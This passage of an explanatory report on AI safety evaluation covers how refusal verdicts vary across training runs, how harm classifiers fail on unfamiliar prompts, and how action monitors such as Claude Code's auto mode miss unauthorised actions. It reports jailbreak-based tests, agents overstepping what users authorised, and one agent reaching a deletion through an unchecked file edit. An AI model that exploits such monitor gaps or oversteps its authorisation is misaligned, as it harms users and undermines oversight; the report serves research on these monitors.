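The table also shows that most of the differences between the assistants come from the individual run. A new pretraining run on the same corpus changed the pattern over five times as much as changing the corpus did, and the order of the three kinds of pair was the same for all 25 corpora. But the corpora all come from five large collections of general text, and a corpus that lacked some subject altogether might make more difference.

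Much of the common part reflects how hard a prompt is to refuse in general. Chang and colleagues could measure this because 1,212 of the prompts combine 300 requests with 91 jailbreak templates. For each assistant, they estimated the overall effect of every template and every request and subtracted both, leaving only what is specific to each combination. Assistants from the same pretraining run correlated more strongly than assistants from different runs, and the subtraction widened this gap from 0.210 to 0.525. Someone who had studied several runs could therefore predict fairly well which requests an assistant from a new run would have difficulty refusing, but much less well how it would treat a particular combination.

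The number of verdicts that would change can only be estimated roughly from a correlation. The estimates here treat an assistant's verdict as whatever it does more often than not, and assume that about half the prompts get refused. If refusal rates follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.811 means that two runs return the same verdict on about 80% of prompts. If instead each assistant either always or never refuses a given prompt, the figure is about 91%. For two assistants from one pretraining run, the corresponding figures are 94% and 99%.

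The part of the verdicts that depends on the pretraining run is distinctive enough to identify that run. Chang and colleagues took one assistant from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for its closest match among the assistants with the other safety-training seed. The match came from the same pretraining run all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. With the same method, they identified the corpus of an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 attempts.

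### Repeating a seed

Recording the pretraining seed hardly helps a developer reproduce the same refusals. Chang and colleagues retrained a model twice from its original seed, and the refusals of assistants built on the three models had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same corpus, the average was 0.814 between assistants from different seeds and 0.985 between assistants from the same pretraining run. Runs that shared only their starting weights or only the order of their data had no higher a correlation than runs that shared neither.

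The rounding differences behind this appear from the first training step. In a test with three runs from the same seed, nearly every block of weights differed by a few parts per million after that step. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. After a full rerun of 69,369 steps, the weights were 94% as far from the original run's as those of a model trained from a different seed.

Safety training is much shorter than pretraining and amplifies these differences much less. When Chang and colleagues repeated it from the same pretrained model with the same seed, the correlation was 0.9999. In these models, repeating only the safety training would have given a correlation of 0.984 and, on the additive model above, missed about nine-tenths of the variation between full runs. A developer who wants to know whether verdicts are settled may still be tempted to repeat only that stage, because it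 takes about 30 GPU-hours for each assistant, compared with about 745 for pretraining.

For a harm classifier, the seed for the final training can matter more than the pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT models by Zhong and colleagues, in which a new seed for the final training added more disagreement on ordinary language tasks than a new pretraining seed did. One likely reason is that the final training of such classifiers usually starts with a new, random output layer, as it did for the toxicity classifiers. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the safety-training seed only shuffled the examples. A classifier built on a frozen assistant is probably an exception, as the experiment with tissue images suggests.

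### Plain and harmless requests

Most users do not write jailbreaks, so results for ordinary prompts matter more for everyday refusals. For one corpus, Chang and colleagues also report results for 1,240 plainly harmful requests and 1,774 harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests come from benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Prompts | Same pretraining run | New run, same seed | New run, new seed |
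|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 0.985 | 0.844 | 0.814 |
| Plainly harmful | 0.990 | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| Harmless | 0.988 | 0.819 | 0.851 |

A new run changed the pattern of refusals least for plainly harmful requests, which the safety data cover most directly. It changed the pattern more for harmless requests, though not the most. The assistants refused only 70% to 78% of the plainly harmful requests, so they were much weaker than a commercial assistant. A stronger assistant would refuse nearly all such requests in every run, so those verdicts would rarely change, whatever the correlation between runs.

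On harmless requests, pairs of runs with the same seed were less alike on average than pairs with different seeds. There is no obvious reason for this, and each average covers only three pairs, so the difference probably reflects which runs the researchers happened to compare.

None of these prompts is completely unlike the safety data. Chang and colleagues removed those that shared much of its wording, but the remaining prompts still cover fraud, weapons and other topics that occur in it. A request like the one for letters from the dead mother has no counterpart in the safety data, and evidence is mixed on how much more training runs disagree on such unfamiliar cases. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed twice as much on photographs in unusual settings, but the toxicity classifiers disagreed only slightly more on unfamiliar collections.

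### How often an assistant refuses

The corpus has much more influence on how often an assistant refuses than on which requests it refuses. Chang and colleagues computed each assistant's average non-refusal rate over all the jailbreak prompts. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variation in this rate between assistants, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the corpus runs from 12% to 70%.

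The order of the safety examples matters for verdicts, even though it barely affected the correlations. A correlation ignores shifts that apply equally to all prompts. If one assistant refuses every prompt five percentage points more often than another, their refusal rates correlate perfectly. But if the second refuses a request 48% of the time, the first refuses it 53% of the time, so the usual verdict changes. Correlations therefore understate how many borderline verdicts a new seed can change.

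Chang and colleagues observed shifts of this size in a side experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2. They repeated only the final stage of safety training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, with three different seeds. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the three resulting models refused 37.3%, 30.9% and 29.7%. On StrongREJECT, which consists of harmful requests, they refused 91.2%, 89.9% and 88.3%. Repeating a run with the same seed never changed a score by more than 1.6 points on any of the seven benchmarks.

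OR-Bench had the widest spread of the seven. *Safety for Whom?* also found over-refusal to be the least stable measure. This is plausibly because the safety data contain more clearly harmful requests than harmless ones that look harmful, so training determines the verdicts on clearly harmful requests much more firmly. Chance differences between training runs therefore affect people whose innocent requests sound alarming more than people whose requests are plainly harmful.

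Training a single assistant on each corpus is also a poor way to compare corpora. One assistant's average non-refusal rate typically differed from its corpus's average by 3.44 percentage points, while the averages for the 25 corpora had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one assistant each, they got the reverse of the ranking based on all six assistants 23.4% of the time.

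### Small models and an unreliable judge

WildGuard, the judge that labelled the replies, counted 52.8% of the replies to jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, but Chang and colleagues estimated the true figure at about 27.8% after auditing a sample by hand. WildGuard missed few replies that complied, and most of its errors were refusals that it labelled as compliance.

Such errors could inflate the correlations in two ways. Assistants from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical replies, so if the judge misreads one, it is likely to misread the others, which would make those assistants look more alike than they are. The judge may also misread replies to certain prompts whichever assistant wrote them, which would make all 150 assistants look too similar. The estimate that nearly four-fifths of the pattern is common to all of them may therefore be too high.

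To check for the problem of identical replies, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four assistants by hand, without knowing which assistant wrote each reply or how WildGuard had labelled it. With only three replies for each prompt, all the correlations were lower. By the human labels, assistants from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.635 and those from different runs at 0.479. WildGuard's labels for the same replies gave 0.773 and 0.570. Under both sets of labels, the correlation was about a quarter lower for assistants from different runs. The interval for the difference in the human labels was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excluded zero. One of the two labellers had registered the prediction in advance and tended to label more replies as refusals, though each person's labels alone also showed the difference.

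A more serious limit is that the assistants tested were far smaller than commercial ones. The gap between assistants from one run and those from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, with no steady trend. Chang and colleagues note that each of ten earlier pretraining runs at seven billion parameters took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so few groups outside large companies could repeat the experiment even at that size.

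### Variation between replies

Verdicts also vary between one finished assistant's replies to the same prompt. Larsen found such variation for 18% to 28% of the harmful prompts tried. Like arbitrariness, this figure counts a prompt if even one of its 20 replies is labelled differently from the others, so it makes the variation look larger than it is. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the majority label of the 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts.

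Part of the variation comes from the labels. Larsen used three (refuse, comply and partial), and on average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. That figure falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also added some variation. Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same reply five times for 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts the judge did not give all five replies the same label.

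Replies varied most on subjects where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. For Llama, 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

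Repeated sampling takes little compute and can show where the deployed assistant's verdicts are inconsistent, but even its most consistent verdicts can change in another training run. Chang and colleagues looked at the prompts that an assistant failed to refuse in at least 90% of its replies. In another assistant from the same pretraining run, 25% of those prompts fell below that rate, partly because 20 replies give only a rough estimate. In an assistant from a new pretraining run on the same corpus, 39.1% did. Some of those prompts will only have fallen to 80%, but a developer would have to compare assistants from separate pretraining runs to find the verdicts that really changed.

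## How well do harm classifiers judge kinds of request they were not trained on?

Harm classifiers judge some kinds of request they were not trained on almost as well as familiar ones, but on other kinds they miss more than half of the harmful requests. Accuracy often drops only slightly when researchers leave a topic out of training, but it usually drops far more when they leave out a whole dataset or test on newly written prompts.

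### Topics removed from training

The most direct test is to delete a subject from the training data and check whether the classifier still flags harmful requests about it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran this test on LEG, a small classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind the verdict. They used WildGuardMix, a public dataset that groups unsafe prompts by risk topic. They deleted all the training examples on four randomly chosen topics and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the data.

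They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. If it catches TP harmful requests, misses FN and wrongly flags FP harmless ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

WildGuardMix gives topics only to unsafe prompts, so a topic's test set presumably contains no harmless prompts and no false positives are possible. If so, an F1 of 62.2% means the classifier caught only 45% of the prompts. Islam and Surdeanu do not report how many test prompts each topic has, but few combinations of small numbers produce their scores. The last two columns below give the smallest counts that fit.

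| Topic removed | F1, full training | F1, topic removed | Caught, full training | Caught, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% | 24 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% | 49 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% | 37 of 38 | 38 of 38 |

In three of the four cases, removing the topic changed the number caught by at most one prompt. The samples are small, so a classifier that catches 38 out of 38 could still miss up to 8% of such requests in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. The test also has no harmless prompts about violence, so a classifier that flagged every prompt about violence would get the same perfect score.

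Copyright was the exception, perhaps because none of the remaining topics was closely related to it. When Islam and Surdeanu removed disinformation, the training data still covered misinformation that causes material harm, and when they removed fraud, it still covered cyberattacks. Another possible reason is that a request to reproduce a copyrighted book may contain no alarming words. Even with full training, LEG was much worse at identifying the offending words in copyright prompts (an F1 of 47.7%) than in any other topic (67.6% or more). Larsen also found Llama's refusals inconsistent on copyright.

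### Newly written prompts

Prompts on familiar topics can still be new in their wording and framing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten harm classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. All nine classifiers for which Young compares the two sets were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

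These figures are hard to compare because the two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts. By Young's totals, 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, against 135 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, though it would recognise no harm in either. Young also reports each classifier's accuracy on all the harmful prompts together, which allows a rough estimate of the share it caught in each set. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

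| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

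LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the mixture of prompts in each set, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public set and the new one. But the top three classifiers did get worse at catching harm.

Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice for developers who expect new kinds of attack. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard-8B, but it wrongly flagged 34% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard-8B. The gap between its results on the two sets is small mostly because it missed many harmful prompts in both.

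The top classifiers' fall has three possible explanations. Their developers may have trained them on the public prompts (contamination), which would inflate the public scores. The new prompts may be harder, particularly as Young wrote them with likely weaknesses in mind. Or the classifiers may have learned the style of the public collections instead of what makes a request harmful. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove contamination. Testing the classifiers on new prompts in the style of the public ones would help separate these explanations, because a classifier that had only memorised the public prompts would do badly on those too. The sample of 145 gives a margin of error of about 8 points, far too small to explain a fall of 57.

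Changing a classifier's instructions can also change its verdicts without retraining. When Young tried seven instruction templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point.

### Finance, medicine and law

Some harmful requests look innocent to anyone who doesn't know the jargon. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so asking how to hide haircuts is asking for help with deception. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,275 items from finance (964), medicine (771) and law (540), and a classifier trained for these fields. The table compares F1 scores for prompts on this test with averages over six public benchmarks.

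| Classifier | Six public benchmarks | Specialist test |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 68.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| ExpGuard without specialist training data | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| ExpGuard | 85.7% | 93.3% |

Specialist requests were therefore not harder for every general classifier. ShieldGemma nearly failed the test, but WildGuard did as well as usual and Aegis-Guard did better. The last two rows give the fairest measure of what specialist examples add, because the two classifiers were trained the same way except that only one was given those examples. The examples added 8 points on prompts but only 0.7 on the assistant's replies, probably because a harmful reply states openly what a jargon-filled question only implies.

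Even those 8 points may partly reflect how Choi and colleagues made the data. GPT-4o wrote the harmful specialist prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, and the harmless ones came from turning Wikipedia articles into instructions. A classifier that learned to tell the prompts apart by how they were made would improve on the test without learning anything about finance.

Three language models labeled each item, and the team kept only items that at least two models put in the same harm category, so the most debatable cases were more likely to be dropped. Experts then checked only the finance labels, and they agreed closely with the models (a kappa of 0.89 for prompts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the experts could see the models' labels while revising them, so some of that agreement may be deference.

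### Whole datasets held out

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text. Like Anthropic's compact classifier, Fomin's is a single layer of weights applied to a language model's internal activations, here those of Llama-3.1-8B. In an ordinary test, with prompts from every dataset in both the training and test portions, its AUC was 0.996. When Fomin retrained it with one dataset left out at a time and tested it on that dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. Given a random malicious prompt and a random harmless one, the classifier scores the harmless one as more likely to be malicious 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

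The drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points for each of the four language models on which Fomin ran both tests. It also varied between datasets. On one mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. However, the two tests used different samples from each collection.

The classifier probably learned partly to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so the source often determines the label. A second classifier, trained on the same internal numbers to identify the source, was right 89.1% of the time. When Fomin removed the information that best identified the source, average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by another 1.75 points, which suggests the classifier's cues for source and for harm overlap. None of the seven remedies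 Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

A narrower training set makes the problem worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on one malicious dataset and one harmless dataset at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on the malicious dataset BeaverTailsEval got 99.5% right on familiar data, but caught only 29.0% of the requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. Fomin's classifier, trained on all the other datasets, caught 42.8% and 90.8% respectively. The two studies differ in other details, but the comparison fits the earlier evidence that varied data make a learner less dependent on a single cue.

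Islam and Surdeanu also tested LEG across datasets. The smaller of their two main versions, trained on WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 86.9% on new prompts from that collection, 82.1% on a collection called AEGIS2.0 and 55.3% on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat score is lower partly because fewer than 7% of its prompts are unsafe, which lowers F1 even when a classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 92% when half the prompts are harmful and only 70% when 7% are. The good result on AEGIS2.0 is partly due to near copies of WildGuardMix prompts. For about a tenth of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts, WildGuardMix contained a prompt so similar that at least nine-tenths of the distinct words in the two appeared in both.

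### Unseen by label, familiar in representation

A request from a held-out dataset can still resemble the training data in the model's internal representations. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of the requests in the two datasets. When Fomin held out both at once, it caught only 44.6%. The model represents the two datasets similarly, so when only one was held out, the classifier had trained on similar requests from the other.

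For the other categories, removing the whole category from training barely changed accuracy. It fell from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% on instructions hidden in emails and other documents. The score on one collection of hidden instructions rose by 9.9 points when the other two were removed from training. Researchers' categories evidently don't match the groups that affect the classifier's accuracy.

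The formula for a single-layer classifier shows why. Suppose a training example x is labelled harmful, and a new request x′ differs from it in the model's internal numbers by δ = ψ(x′) − ψ(x). The total that determines the score then changes by exactly

$$W^\top \psi(x') - W^\top \psi(x) = W^\top \delta$$

If the total for x is 4 and the classifier flags anything above zero, it will also flag x′ unless the difference lowers the total by 4 or more. A new request that is very close to x gets the same verdict. A distant request also does if it differs from x only in ways that the weights don't respond to. This might be true of a request on a new topic when the weights respond mainly to phrasing.

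Wang and colleagues found evidence that some classifiers respond mainly to phrasing. They trained a classifier on AdvBench and ordinary harmless instructions, then had GPT-4o make the AdvBench prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier still flagged 79.4% of these harmless prompts, but only 4.0% after GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the familiar phrasing.

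For a classifier like this, whether a request resembles the training data depends on its phrasing rather than its topic. This may explain much of the difference between the test results. The topics that Islam and Surdeanu removed still resembled the rest of WildGuardMix in style and source, whereas Young and Fomin changed the style, the source or both. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers trained on one format, such as single prompts, also often fail when the same harm appears in a conversation or in the log of an agent's actions.

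Some classifiers depend less on surface cues than others. Wang and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which contain words like "kill". Islam and Surdeanu trained the larger version of the LEG classifier separately on two datasets. It flagged 22.0% of the safe prompts when trained on AEGIS2.0 and 1.6% when trained on WildGuardMix.

A developer who wants to know whether a request is new to a classifier should therefore check its nearest neighbours in the model's representation as well as a list of topics. For the letters from the dead mother, that search might turn up the scam messages, which would make the refusal unsurprising.

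### What the scores leave open

None of these tests shows whether another run would have returned the same verdicts. If two runs of LEG each caught 14 of the 31 copyright prompts, they could agree on all 31 or on as few as 3. High accuracy limits how much runs can disagree, so the doubt is greatest for the kinds of request that classifiers judge badly.

Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG with three different seeds for their main results, but they report only the average and spread of the scores. The larger version, trained on WildGuardMix, had a standard deviation of 0.44 points on the WildGuardMix test set, 3.14 on ToxicChat and 0.04 on AEGIS2.0. Even runs with equal scores can disagree about individual prompts.

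Refitting Fomin's classifier on the same examples should barely change its verdicts, because the method that fits its single layer uses no random numbers, but building it on a different language model can change them a great deal. On a held-out collection of 1,054 attack prompts, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9%, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Those two models differ in size, design and training data, so we can't infer from this comparison how much the verdicts would change if a developer pretrained one of the models again from a different seed.

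## What happens when the unseen case is an action rather than a request?

When the unseen case is an action, the right verdict often depends on facts that the action doesn't contain. No amount of training can make a classifier reliably right if it never receives those facts. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem by holding an operation constant and changing only the evidence that someone had permitted it. Each of its 50 scenarios puts one operation, such as a refund or a code deployment, into two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled the 200 contexts and agreed on 186.

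Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard as a control. It does well on public collections of harmful requests, but it allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations in the test set, along with all 80 permitted ones. This failure is expected because none of the nine harm categories in its policy covers who may issue a refund.

### Why actions are harder to cover

The harm in a request usually depends mostly on its wording, but the harm in an action depends much more on circumstances. An agent with delegated authority to make a refund may do so until someone revokes that authority. The command "git reset --hard" discards uncommitted code changes, so it can destroy a week's work but is harmless if there are no such changes. Deleting a file matters less if the user has a backup.

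Developers keep connecting agents to new tools, and each tool brings operations that no earlier training example contains. A familiar operation can also have a new effect. Coding agents routinely edit text files, but if a job scheduler reads its list of jobs from one of those files, deleting a line cancels someone's scheduled job.

The fact that determines whether an action is allowed may also emerge only after the agent has started work. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentBoundary* that an instruction may not specify which resource the agent will touch or what permissions apply to it. From such an instruction alone, even a perfect judge could not tell whether the task will end in a forbidden action.

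### The facts behind the shared-folder verdict

Suppose the classifier watching the folder agent receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent has just issued the command that removes eleven colleagues' access.

| Fact that bears on the verdict | Does the classifier receive it? |
|---|---|
| The user said "clean up" and never mentioned access | Yes |
| How many people lose access, and who | Only if the command names them |
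| Who owns the folder (an owner may remove people, but a guest may not) | No, because the agent read this in a tool's output |
| Whether the project is over | Only if the user mentioned it |
| Whether any of the eleven is using the folder now | No |
| Whether the user can restore access quickly | No, though the model may know how the tool works |

Only the first fact is certain to reach the classifier. Suppose that 20 of every 100 such commands lack permission and that all 100 look the same to it. Training then pushes the score towards 0.2, the share of harmful labels on identical inputs. A threshold of 0.5 passes all 100 commands and misses the 20 harmful ones, while a threshold below 0.2 blocks all 100, including the 80 that are fine. A rule that blocked a random share p of them would miss a share 1 − p of the harmful commands and wrongly block a share p of the harmless ones, so for any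 p

$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-block rate} = (1-p) + p = 1$$

One labelled example was enough to settle the nurse's verdict, but more examples don't help here because identical inputs have conflicting labels. With the threshold at 0.5, nearly every training run would produce a classifier that passes the command, so the verdict would be settled but wrong one time in five.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that for any fixed body of information, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate at each miss rate, and no rule or combination of classifiers using the same information can do better. Only better information can lower that limit. The choice of what information a classifier receives is part of its training recipe, and for actions it may matter more than the labels.

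### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, a working system that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user, has this problem. Most actions never reach its classifier. According to Anthropic, read-only tools run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project directory, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

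In the version Anthropic describes, the classifier is a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long written prompt. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that its arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they could contain hostile instructions.

Anthropic instructs the first of the classifier's two stages to err towards blocking. The second stage gets the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. The prompt has more than twenty default block rules, in four groups:

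- destroying data or sending it outside;
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs;
- trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source;
- bypassing review or affecting other people, which includes changing shared resources that the agent did not create.

After the block rules, the classifier applies a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares. Then it checks what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion.

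These rules would block the folder action even if the user owned the folder and the project had ended, which would be a false alarm. A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent gets the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of the restricted input. If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs, but the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. Extra information can't make the best possible rule worse, but a real model can use it badly. Anthropic suspects that longer transcripts are harder to read and give the agent's framing more influence. The test set had only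 52 actions, so a small drop could also be due to chance.

More recently, Anthropic has added specific facts to the classifier's input instead of whole transcripts. Anthropic reports that the classifier now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work. Before a push, it also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since the same push can be routine to one destination and a leak to another. The classifier isn't given similar information about who owns the folder or who has used it recently.

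### What Anthropic measured

The 52 cases are what Anthropic calls overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user would approve. The full system missed 17% of them. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real calls. Adding the second stage therefore removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks but more than doubled the number of overeager actions missed.

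If 17% means 9 of 52, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. That interval is approximate, because 6.6% doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 52, and Anthropic may have averaged over repeated runs. The sample also includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

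In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Auto mode alone blocked 800 of them, and the tester alone blocked 6. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

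The testers were not protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than they would be at their jobs. The study also planted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's figures from real use also favor auto mode, though less firmly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

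### A test of ambiguous permission

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate. The researchers wrote 128 prompts that asked an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the instruction was, how many targets it could cover, and whether the targets were low-risk or high-risk. The agent ran each prompt once in an isolated environment with auto mode on, and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

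A mechanical rule defined which targets each prompt authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and whether the area was low-risk or high-risk. Claude Opus judged each action against that rule. A person independently checked 50 of the judgments and agreed with 44. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Much of this happened because the classifier never checked the action. The agent often could not find the command for deleting a stored file, so it edited the file that listed the stored files, which had the same effect. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues argue that checking authorisation properly would require facts about the environment,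 which the classifier by design does not receive.

They call their labels objective, but a mechanical rule can still involve a debatable choice. In a quarter of the prompts, the user asks about "the stale jobs" without saying "my", and the rule authorises cancelling only the user's own. In another quarter, the user only remarks that a job "could use attention", and the rule counts this as permission to cancel it. Anthropic's prompt treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, so some of the 22 blocks counted as wrong may be correct under Anthropic's own rules.

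| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Not applicable |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Real calls by employees' agents | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Commands planted among testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous permission, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% of 111 |
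| Ambiguous permission, checked actions only | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% of 69 |

These miss rates are not comparable, because each reflects how hard the chosen cases are as well as how good the classifier is. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the overeager actions arose as an agent was doing something the user wanted. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. None of these sets is a random sample of the dangerous actions that agents attempt.

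### When the classifier has the evidence

Models can judge permission well when the prompt contains the evidence. Two of the eight systems that Jing and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly from a prompt that gave the policy, the request and the relevant grants as text. On 1,215 further requests from public access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. Safeguard was right only 84.2% of the time, mainly because it refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, including a woman's request to see an expense claim she had submitted.

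Some blocks in these tests resulted from unreadable answers rather than judgments. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for its decision together with a structured list of reasons, the system could not read its answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, and it blocked the operation each time. In one such run, no forbidden operation went ahead, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones did. Forcing the answers into a readable format raised that to 71 and still let no forbidden operation through, so the two versions would look equal to anyone who counted only the forbidden operations they stopped.

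Classifiers do much worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave four classifiers a user's instruction, a screenshot with a text description of the screen, and the agent's next action. People with the same information labelled each of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best classifier, built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right on 79.9%. For 58 of the actions, the researchers had altered the computer's state so that a tempting shortcut would do damage. One task was to clear a user's YouTube history from a browser that also held other history worth keeping. No classifier got more than 57% of these 58 actions right, and answering "allowed" every time would have scored 53%.

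Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also let an agent carry out 45 tasks of this kind. It finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely without a classifier, and again finished 28 safely when the Gemini classifier checked every step. The classifier turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that would have ended safely. Ray shows why a score on recorded actions predicts this result poorly. Blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, so the guarded agent meets situations that the recordings don't contain.

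### From refusing in words to refusing in deeds

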